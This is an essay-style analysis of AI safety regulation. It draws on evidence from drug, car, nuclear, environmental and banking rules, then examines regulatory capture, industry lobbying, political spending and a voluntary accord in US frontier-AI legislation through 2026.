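Public choice theory attributes slow drug approval to officials' incentives. An official who approves a dangerous drug will have to answer for it, while one who delays a good drug rarely will, because the patients who die waiting do not know that it could have saved them. Officials who had to approve AI models would have the same reason to be slow.

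Congress passed the 1962 law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who argue that the law would have done little to prevent that tragedy and has caused deaths for six decades. They are right that requiring proof of effectiveness was an odd response to an unsafe drug. But thalidomide harmed few American babies, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it under an older law that covered only safety. Prior approval therefore prevented a disaster in the United States before Congress passed the law that Peltzman criticised.

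Peltzman, unlike most critics of AI rules, included disasters in his calculation. According to a 1970s summary in Reason magazine, he estimated the benefit of preventing a "typical" disaster, such as thalidomide, through two more years of testing. That benefit depends heavily on which disaster is considered typical. Suppose that stricter testing causes 1,000 deaths a year by delaying good drugs. It would cause more deaths than it prevented if it stopped a disaster that kills 10,000 people once every 20 years, or 500 a year on average, but would save far more lives than it lost if it stopped one that kills a million people once a century, or 10,000 a year.

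### Drivers who feel safer

Economists' most thorough tests of the idea that safety rules backfire have been on cars. In the 1960s the US government made manufacturers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, tougher windscreens and energy-absorbing steering columns. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks. He found that the rules had not reduced total deaths (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*), because deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars offset any lives saved inside them.

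Later studies mostly found less extra risk-taking by drivers than Peltzman had. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the direct benefit of the safety equipment was much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no extra risk-taking.

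Laws requiring people to wear seat belts allow a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), compared all the states from 1983 to 1997. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians should die when more drivers wear them. But people also buckle up more when driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful, so Cohen and Einav used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused.

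They found fewer deaths inside cars and no significant change in deaths outside them. They estimated that raising seat belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536. Belt use rose by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by 11 where they needed another reason.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with another 22 years of data. The stricter laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 per cent, while the effect of the weaker ones depended on the statistical method. Most estimates again showed no extra deaths outside cars. But several estimates that gave populous states more weight showed a rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths after states moved from a weak law to a strict one.

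Peltzman's effect may be larger for other equipment. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, cite their earlier finding that riskier driving appeared to cancel out the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes. They also argue that most research on car safety can't establish what causes accidents, because it relies on crash tests or police reports and leaves out drivers who avoided a crash. They are less critical of comparisons between states, such as the seat belt studies.

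This is the best available evidence on Lyons's warning that official certification of AI models would create a false sense of security. People sometimes take less care when a rule protects them, which usually reduces the rule's benefit without eliminating it. But an AI developer with a certificate has less reason than a driver to stay careful, because a driver who crashes is likely to be hurt, while the developer may bear little of the harm from an epidemic.

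### Permits, lawsuits and published reports

Nuclear power, which Hanson and Tabarrok both cite, may be a worse case than medicines, because strict safety rules may have caused deaths by keeping people dependent on coal. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. If coal smoke kills 20 people per billion kilowatt-hours, generating the same electricity from coal would cause about 160 extra deaths a year. Nuclear regulators have little reason to consider these deaths, because nobody will blame them for pollution from coal plants.

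It is harder to say how much safety rules contributed to nuclear power's decline. American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, many of them before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive. Changing safety rules also made builders redo finished work. More recently, two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than 30 billion dollars, at least twice the original estimate, and started about seven years late. The builders had begun with an incomplete design, and their main contractor went bankrupt. Regulation is probably responsible for a substantial share of the industry's high costs, but not all of them.

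The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 only requires federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of what they plan to do or approve. Tabarrok complains that oil and gas projects have exemptions from it that solar and wind farms lack, and he compares it to proposals for licensing AI models. But NEPA is in form a disclosure rule rather than a licensing rule, which makes it a more awkward example for supporters of modest AI rules.

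Environmental review became a barrier because opponents of a project can sue by claiming the study is incomplete, and a judge can halt the project until the agency redoes it. Agencies write longer studies to protect themselves. In the 2010s a full environmental impact statement took four and a half years on average, although most projects needed only a much shorter review. A reporting rule for AI developers could also become a barrier if a court could block a model's release over a flaw in the paperwork. This is much less likely if the only penalty is a fine and only the government can impose it.

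The Toxics Release Inventory is a more encouraging precedent. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release, but the program doesn't require them to get permission to operate. Reported releases fell by nearly half in a little over a decade. Companies estimate their own figures, so part of the fall may not reflect a real reduction in releases.

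### Clean air, lead and the ozone layer

The largest success that supporters of regulation cite is the Clean Air Act. In its 2011 study *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020*, the US Environmental Protection Agency forecast that the law's 1990 amendments would prevent more than 230,000 early deaths in 2020. The agency's summary, *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act*, put the benefits for that year at almost $2 trillion and the direct costs at $65 billion.

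The EPA was judging its own work, but the benefit would exceed the cost even if the agency's estimate were far too high. About 85 per cent of the estimated benefit, or 1.7 trillion dollars, came from preventing early deaths. If the EPA had overstated the number of deaths prevented tenfold, that part of the benefit would still be 170 billion dollars, well above the cost. This doesn't mean every part of the law is worth having, as Yandle's scrubber example showed.

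Totals for all federal rules are less reliable. The White House budget office estimated that major rules issued between 1992 and 2002 had yearly benefits of $146 billion to $230 billion and yearly costs of $36 billion to $42 billion. The Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Benefits* points out that such totals include only rules for which agencies estimated both costs and benefits in dollars, which excludes most significant rules.

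In January 2026 the EPA stopped calculating the monetary value of better health when it sets limits on air pollution, according to Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*. The agency has also been repealing standards for cars and power plants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates the cost of the resulting air pollution at about $780 billion, in addition to the damage to the climate. If that estimate is roughly right, removing a good rule can be as expensive a government failure as adding a bad one.

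Leaded petrol shows what can happen when a government waits for experience before regulating. American companies began selling it in 1923, and within two years doctors were warning that it would slowly poison the public. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research. The government left that research largely to the industry and began to phase out lead only in the 1970s. The average amount of lead in American children's blood has since fallen by more than 90 per cent. Cochrane expects people to notice side effects and deal with them, but lead damaged children's brains too gradually for any single case to stand out.

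Governments acted sooner on CFCs, chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists predicted in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987, before most of the damage had happened, governments agreed to cut production, and the layer is now slowly recovering. This was a good rule even though it had a bootlegger as well as Baptists. The chemical company DuPont held patents on several promising substitutes and may have hoped to gain customers from the phase-out.

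### What rules cost in the end

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official cost forecasts for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with later estimates of their actual costs. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

The low cost of some pollution rules is weaker evidence for regulation than it seems. Some rules cost little because companies did not fully obey them, or because there was less pollution to remove than the agency had expected, and in those cases the benefits were smaller too. Federal agencies underestimated the cost of removing each unit of pollution about as often as they overestimated it.

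The study also covered only direct costs, leaving out managers' attention and slower innovation, the kinds of friction that Krishnan thinks matter most at AI companies. An earlier version, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), cites economic models in which the full cost of regulation is 30 to 50 per cent higher than what companies spend on complying.

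Rules that let companies choose how to comply, or trade permits to pollute, consistently cost less than agencies had predicted. Industry had warned that cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations might cost $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton sold for about $150. Power stations had learned to mix in far more low-sulphur coal than engineers had thought they could. The first American cost estimate for the CFC phase-out was also too high, because nobody foresaw that a new coolant would work in car air conditioners.

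*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) brought together a later set of studies, which made 34 comparisons between forecasts and results. Twelve of these looked at cost, which agencies had overestimated in 10 cases. In the other 22, the rules did as well as predicted or better in 12 cases and worse in 10. Some errors were very large. In 2013, a rule requiring biofuel in petrol and diesel may have cost up to 1,400 per cent more than forecast, judging by the price of the credits that fuel companies had to buy.

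One of those studies found that letting power stations trade sulphur dioxide permits, a policy many economists admire, moved pollution towards the crowded eastern states. As a result, the damage to health in 2002 was several billion dollars higher than it would have been under the same limits without trading.

*A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023), the most recent review, covers 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. It finds that cost forecasts go wrong most often because agencies misjudge what companies were already doing or fail to allow for new technology. Both mistakes are likely with AI, because methods change every few months and developers already do some of the safety testing that a rule would require.

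None of these samples is random, because researchers choose rules that left good data. Morgenstern warns against drawing statistical conclusions from so few cases. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* observes that both sides in a dispute over a rule usually argue from forecasts, and that few people later check those forecasts. Three of the studies in Morgenstern's collection were possible because the Toxics Release Inventory had recorded what factories emitted, so a disclosure rule can also help people find out whether other rules work.

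### Before the accident or after it

Aviation regulation fits Cochrane's advice fairly closely. The US government began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft in 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight. Aircraft companies had asked for the rules because the public was afraid to fly. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. Better engines and the airlines' own interest in avoiding crashes must account for part of that record, and there was no unregulated airline industry to compare it with.

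Safety regulation of American steamboats started badly. Boilers often exploded, and after a disaster killed about 150 people near Cincinnati, Congress passed a law in 1838 that required safe boilers and "suitable" lifeboats but defined neither. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and most people who understood boilers had a financial interest in building them. Accidents continued. In 1852, 33 days after another disaster, Congress wrote detailed standards for boilers and started to license pilots and engineers, but left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, blew up on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,700 people. Congress did not create a national inspection service with qualified staff and broad powers until 1871, and that service's successors still inspect vessels today.

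This history supports learning from experience, but it also shows that a government may take 33 years to learn. The early laws failed because they were vague and the inspectors lacked either knowledge or independence. AI regulators would also struggle to find inspectors with both, since the people who know most about frontier models work, or hope to work, for the companies that build them. Even an experienced regulator can come to depend on an industry's engineers. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

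Rules made too early can address the wrong danger. In a 2024 interview with Pethokoukis, Bronwyn Howell, a regulation specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, gave the example of Britain's "red flag" law, which required someone to walk ahead of a motor vehicle with a flag. In her view, it treated cars like runaway horses, although they were easier to control, and taught pedestrians to watch the flag instead of the car. Parliament had passed the law in 1865 for heavy steam engines, about 20 years before the first petrol cars, and did not exempt cars until 1896. Part of the mistake was therefore keeping an old rule after the technology had changed, and an expiry date might have prevented it.

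Howell also doubts that drug testing is a good template for AI. A drug company knows roughly who might be harmed, since those are the people who take the drug, and it controls how the drug is made and sold. An AI developer may not know what its model can do, and anyone can adapt a model that is available to download. These differences are good reasons to doubt that an approval test would catch every danger, and also that companies would catch them all without one.

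### Disasters too rare to count

Researchers could measure the effect of seat belt laws because tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads every year. They can't do the same for rules against rare disasters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent each year, and a rule may have cut it to half a per cent. The chance of fifty years without a catastrophe is 61 per cent if the rule does nothing and 78 per cent if it works. Someone who began 50 per cent confident that the rule works should be only 56 per cent confident after those fifty years. It would take more than 400 years without a catastrophe to raise that to 90 per cent.

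Nuclear meltdowns are too rare to compare how well different countries' safety rules work. The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, and the three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, melted the cores of five reactors. The accidents are better evidence of why regulators fail. After Fukushima, a commission of Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the plant's operator and its regulators. This was regulatory capture, and it made the rules too weak.

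Rules for dangerous pathogens are just as hard to judge. In 1978 smallpox infected and killed a medical photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, a year after the last natural case. Governments then agreed to keep the virus at only two sites worldwide. No known smallpox outbreak has come from a laboratory since, but that might have been true without the agreement. Inspectors can count smaller accidents, such as torn gloves and failed seals, but a fall in reported accidents could mean laboratories have become safer or their staff have stopped reporting.

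Bank capital rules are the clearest example of safety regulation that may have increased a catastrophic risk. They require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. Before 2008, an American bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated securities backed by similar loans. Many banks therefore bought these securities, held too little capital against them, and lost money at the same time when house prices fell. Without any capital rule, though, they might have held even less capital.

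Governments tightened bank rules after the 2008 financial crisis, and the big banks survived the 2020 pandemic. But governments and central banks also spent trillions of dollars supporting the economy that year, so nobody can say how much the new rules helped.

### Which cases resemble AI

No industry matches AI on every point that matters.

| Case | When the main rules came | The harm | Who knew most about it |
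|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | About 50 years after the first warnings | Common and hard to see | Outside doctors and scientists |
| CFCs | Before most of the damage | Global and slow | University scientists |
| Aviation | After many crashes | Up to hundreds of deaths at a time | Manufacturers and government engineers |
| Medicines | After drug disasters | Up to thousands of victims | Companies and agency reviewers |
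| Reactors | Before the first major commercial accident | Rare and very large | Government and industry |
| Bank capital | After earlier banking crises | Rare and very large | Mostly the banks |
| Frontier AI | Before any mass-casualty accident | Possibly rare and enormous | Mostly the developers |

Lead and CFCs were relatively easy to regulate because governments had to restrict only a few known substances, which inspectors could measure and which had substitutes. Nobody can yet measure the danger of an AI model as confidently. CFCs are a better guide to AI regulation in one respect, because governments acted on a scientific forecast of global harm and turned out to be right.

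Regulation of medicines and nuclear power looks deadly because it held back products that can save lives. AI may be similar if it speeds up medical research, which is why Barnett counted deaths from delay as a harm of a pause. The bank capital rules come closest to having increased the risk they were meant to reduce, and they show the danger of any rule that leads every company to rely on the same test or rating.

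The record suggests that safety rules usually reduce common, measurable harms, though often by less than the government promised. Their direct costs are more often below the forecast than above it, with a few expensive exceptions. Studies that compare forecasts with results find few rules that clearly did more harm than good. But those studies mostly cover pollution, and they would not count the loss when regulation deters a company from developing a medicine.

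There is so little evidence about rare catastrophes that economists' conclusions depend almost entirely on which cases they consider. An economist who thinks first of the FDA will expect an AI regulator to be too strict, and one who thinks of Fukushima or the banks will expect it to be too lenient. Neither has enough historical evidence to estimate confidently how often a rule against AI catastrophe would fail. The type of rule is a somewhat better guide than the industry. Officials with the power to withhold approval stopped thalidomide but also delayed drugs for high blood pressure. The Toxics Release Inventory could not have blocked or delayed a product, because it only requires companies to report the toxic chemicals they release.

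## Who has shaped AI safety laws, and in which direction

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed four bills on frontier AI since 2024, so economists can now study the AI industry's influence directly instead of predicting it only from how medicines and nuclear reactors are regulated. AI companies have asked for some rules, fought others and spent heavily on elections. Most have pushed for weaker rules most of the time. Weakening rules can also be regulatory capture, though critics of AI safety rules usually warn about a different kind.

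### Capture in two directions

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars diagnose capture far too easily. By their definition, an industry captures regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. They argue that anyone alleging capture should define the public interest clearly enough to be proved wrong, then show that policy moved away from it and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused a good part of the shift. It is not enough to show that the industry had a motive, or that large firms do well under a rule, since they might do well by luck or because the rule is good for everyone.

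Stigler worried about rules that keep out competitors, which Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture. They call the reverse corrosive capture, in which companies get a rule weakened, left unenforced or abolished. One method is preemption, in which a national government overrides state rules. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand it.

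The right remedy depends on the direction of industry influence. A legislature should repeal a rule that only protects incumbents, but repealing a useful rule that companies have weakened would give those companies the rest of what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss also think most capture is weak, meaning that lobbying reduces a rule's benefits but leaves the public better off than with no rule.

A company's position on a bill is some evidence of which kind of capture to expect. Suppose a rule would cost a large developer 20 million dollars a year, but would hold back smaller rivals who would otherwise take 50 million of its profits. The developer should support the rule, but would have reason to oppose it if the rivals would take only 5 million. So a large developer that spends money to defeat a bill probably expects to lose more by complying than it would gain from weaker competition, although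 it may also be holding out for a weaker bill.

The text of a law is better evidence of who shaped it and in which direction. A law that works as an entry barrier imposes heavy fixed costs on newcomers, and incumbents resist exempting newcomers from it. Under corrosive capture, lawmakers drop duties from later drafts after companies object to them.

### What insiders expected in early 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted their interviews in January and February 2024, about when Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank employees. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and in two of those the expert played it down. One said developers had not yet made enough money from AI to need protecting. The other, an economist at a think tank, said regulatory barriers to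 entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

The experts thought companies relied mainly on persuasion. Agenda-setting, or influencing what officials think the problem is, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, funding and other influence over academics in 10, and withholding or selecting information in 9. Experts named donations and gifts as an important channel in only 4. In one interview, the experts said that companies regularly tell officials that rules would stop the United States winning an AI arms race with China.

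A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. Those competitors could be other large companies, so such a law would not necessarily be a barrier to startups.

Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy at the time, which is unsurprising because there were so few rules to capture. The interviewers chose people partly through personal referrals and asked them about harmful corporate influence, not about cases in which companies had improved a policy. The results are a useful list of methods to look for, but they can't show how often any of them works.

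Thomas Metcalf is more pessimistic in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025). He thinks AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few companies hold most of the power. He also finds existing proposals for preventing capture inadequate. His definition of capture covers powerful organisations that use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. This fits a company that obtains a licensing scheme much better than one that defeats a safety bill.

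But the conditions Metcalf lists make corrosive capture just as likely. A few companies that understand a technical subject better than officials do can use that advantage to get a strict rule or to avoid one. His argument is a good reason to expect companies to influence the rules, but it doesn't show whether they will make them stricter or weaker.

Counting instances of influence has a similar limit. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* checked 100 news articles about three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act for 27 patterns of corporate capture, and found 249 cases. The count shows that journalists often described companies trying to influence policy. Carpenter and Moss would still ask whether the companies had made the resulting policy worse for the public.

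### From a licence to a veto

Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 is the best-known evidence that leading AI companies seek regulation to keep out competitors. He proposed that a new agency license AI models above some level of ability and have the power to withdraw those licences. But he also said the rules should not burden small companies or open-source projects, which suggests he was not trying to keep them out.

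OpenAI, however, lobbied for lighter regulation. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. Wei and colleagues observe that companies which support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. OpenAI did not keep campaigning for a licence, and in May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

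In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a serious AI safety bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle AI safety regulation. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, supported the bill, and so did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

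This pattern is hard to reconcile with a scheme by incumbents to shut out startups. Startup investors did fear the bill, and they may have been right that it would hurt some of their companies. But three of the largest incumbents evidently did not expect the bill to protect them enough to make up for its cost.

Newsom's veto in September 2024 is weaker evidence of corrosive capture than it first appears. The companies wanted the veto, but so did well-known academics and several Democratic members of Congress. Newsom said he rejected the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so might give the public a false sense of security. The industry had not asked him to regulate smaller models too. Nobody outside his office knows how much the lobbying affected him.

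### What disappeared from later bills

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, split the companies again. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final vote, pointing out that the leading developers already did much of what it required. That fits the staffer's description of a company that wants its existing practices written into law. OpenAI did not endorse the bill and asked Newsom to treat companies that followed European or federal arrangements as complying with California's rules. Trade associations opposed it.

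A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have made large developers hire independent auditors from 2030, but the final version dropped that requirement. New York weakened its RAISE Act more. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, she negotiated changes that brought the law close to SB 53, removing the ban and cutting the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the result.

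| Bill | Outcome | Toughest provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | New agency removed by amendment, the rest lost in the veto |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | Compulsory audits removed |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | Ban on unsafe releases removed, first fine cut by nine-tenths |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

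Some of these changes may have improved the bills. Ball had good reasons to fear a new agency with a vague mandate, and a ban on "unreasonable" risk gives officials similar discretion. The lower fine is harder to defend on those grounds, because it reduces neither paperwork nor officials' powers. A 1-million-dollar fine is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in 20 billion dollars a year. If breaking the rule saves such a company more than the fine, only the bad publicity will deter it.

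With SB 315, Illinois became the first state to require the audits that California had dropped. Companies will have to pay for these audits, so the law is evidence that the industry cannot always weaken safety legislation, and that a state legislating after others does not necessarily copy the weakest law.

The industry's larger effort has been to stop states from regulating AI at all. In 2025 several of the biggest technology companies backed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The proposal is the clearest attempt at corrosive capture in this history because it contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

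State legislators have also faced pressure from the federal government. The White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, to drop an AI transparency bill in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia kept criticising the industry's political money and won his race for the state senate. Pressure from officials counts as capture only if companies were behind it, and these officials might have opposed the bill because they wanted to beat China in AI or disliked regulation.

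### Who has to comply, and at what cost

SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold. A startup with $20 million in sales is exempt from most of the rules, even if it trains a very large model. In California it would still have to publish some basic information about that model and report serious incidents.

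Because of these thresholds, most of the entry-barrier argument fails for the state laws. If compliance cost 25 million dollars a year, which is Scott Alexander's guess for safety tests, that would be 5 per cent of revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold and about 0.1 per cent for one with revenue of 20 billion. The smaller company would be at a real disadvantage, but it would already be a large business and would have paid almost nothing to comply while it was growing. A company trying to keep out competitors would want the rules to apply much earlier in their growth.

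A revenue threshold is more likely to miss a dangerous newcomer than to crush a harmless one, because a laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a dangerous model without earning any revenue. Ball co-wrote a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) on regulating companies instead of models, and it suggests a trigger that avoids this problem, such as a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing power.

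Europe is a better place to look for entry barriers. The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply above a certain amount of computing power, even to companies with little revenue. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned the French startup Mistral, which hired a former government minister, Cédric O, and lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. Mistral presumably expected the rules to hurt it. Other experts described attempts to raise the computing threshold and widen the exemption for open-source models. All of these changes would have weakened the law, whether a newcomer or a large company sought them.

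Most estimates of the AI Act's costs predate it. In 2021 the Centre for European Policy Studies and its partners told the European Commission that a company without a quality management system might spend 193,000 to 330,000 euros setting one up, and about 71,000 a year maintaining it. That could be a serious expense for a ten-person firm that sells software for screening job applicants. But these forecasts cover products that the act classes as high-risk, not frontier models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules after companies complained about the burden, so many firms have not yet had to pay.

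Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what SB 53 has cost the companies it covers. Economists who say laws like it are too expensive are guessing, as are supporters who say they cost next to nothing. The law's first year would be a good time to measure this, before developers forget which of their safety work they would have done anyway.

### Two companies' allies in the midterm elections

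Political donations have become more important since the four experts mentioned them in 2024. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

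The money came from two opposing camps. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules and a single federal law that overrides state laws, received money from Andreessen Horowitz's founders and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It and its affiliates had raised over $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic was the main corporate backer of Public First, which wants binding rules for frontier developers. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts Anthropic's gifts to Public First's nonprofit arm at $40 million.

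*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The condition may have little effect, because a gift for one purpose frees other money for another, and the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single reporting period (Axios, *AI+ Government*).

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's assembly and was running for Congress, but he lost. A politician in another state might conclude that writing an AI safety law would attract attack advertisements, and this deterrent could matter more to the industry than the seat. Such influence is also hard to trace, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write.

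Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that AI industry groups did badly in the general election while pro-safety groups won big. Gage counts three competitive races that Leading the Future entered, and it lost all three, though Hashim counts only one as competitive. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs on the industry side had reported spending $27.9 million, and those that wanted more safety rules or opposed the industry's power more broadly had reported spending $44.4 million.

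These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the candidates the anti-industry groups attacked were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Leading the Future had also done well in the primaries by backing likely winners. CNBC reported at the time that 25 of its 28 candidates had already won. Supporting a safe candidate does not change the result of an election, but it may make the winner more willing to talk to the donor's lobbyists.

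Olson's theory explains both why the industry raised more money and why it lost at the polls. A few companies with billions at stake organised quickly. But Olson thought an industry had outsized power only over questions that mattered mainly to itself. AI had come to matter to many voters too. According to Gage, they voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and 56 per cent said in an exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Most of that anger was about electricity, land and jobs, so it may not produce good rules about pathogens.

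The split between the companies also doesn't easily fit a simple story of capture. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the researcher Molly White, who thinks the political fight mirrors the commercial competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. She may be right. If Anthropic already spends more on safety than its rivals, a law that makes them all spend the same would help Anthropic, and Yandle would recognise it as a bootlegger. But the rivals who would pay are mostly other large companies, and a law that forces them to be more careful might be what the public needs. Tullock would still have objected to the cost of the political fight, since each side spent much of its money cancelling out the other's.

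### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026 the leading AI companies signed a set of safety commitments with President Trump. In early December, officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to put the commitments into practice, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

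Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, quoting Semafor, that the accord is nonbinding. A company can miss a deadline without breaking the law, though breaking a promise to the president may be uncomfortable. The companies will also hire their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. But the companies have agreed to hire them by the end of 2026, while Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

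The accord is not an entry barrier, since it does not prevent anyone else from building or selling a model, but it might still weaken regulation. Some of the experts interviewed in 2024 worried that companies use voluntary commitments to set the agenda for regulation, by persuading officials that responsible people are already dealing with the problem. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies also use safety techniques to influence the law against oversight. The experts' worry will look justified if the signatories later cite the accord as a reason to override state laws or drop compulsory audits. But Congress could instead use what the auditors learn to write a binding standard, in which case the accord will have helped.

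### Why it is too early to rule out an entry barrier

Most companies have tried to weaken or block AI safety laws, and the laws have often ended up closer to what the companies wanted. The record therefore looks more like corrosive capture than entry-barrier capture. The evidence does not fully meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because people disagree about whether the deleted provisions would have served the public, and nobody has shown how much lobbying contributed to the deletions. The cut in New York's fines probably comes closest to meeting the test. But the public may still be better off with the weakened law than with no law, in which case this would be weak capture at most.

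An economist who expects regulatory capture can take this history as support for that expectation, but not for the conclusion usually drawn from it. If companies mainly succeed in making rules too weak, the likely failure is a law that does too little about the danger. Repealing such a law would save some paperwork but would not reduce the danger.

The record covers how legislatures wrote the laws, but regulatory agencies often change after they start work. Carpenter and Moss quote an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railway commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter proves only what Olney expected. SB 53 came into force in January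 2026, and the RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect in January 2027, so AI regulators have not had time to adopt the industry's view in this way.

Large developers may also come to like the rules once they have paid to comply. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that big American textile companies stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust after they had installed the equipment it required, and he inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier against newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also explain why the companies stopped asking. Stronger evidence that large AI developers value safety laws as a barrier would be requests from them that a state lower its revenue threshold or extend compulsory audits to companies now exempt. They would have more to gain from the kind of control over releases that the federal government began to exercise in 2026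 than from state laws, none of which so far lets an official decide which models may enter the market.

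## How the US government used its power over AI models in 2026

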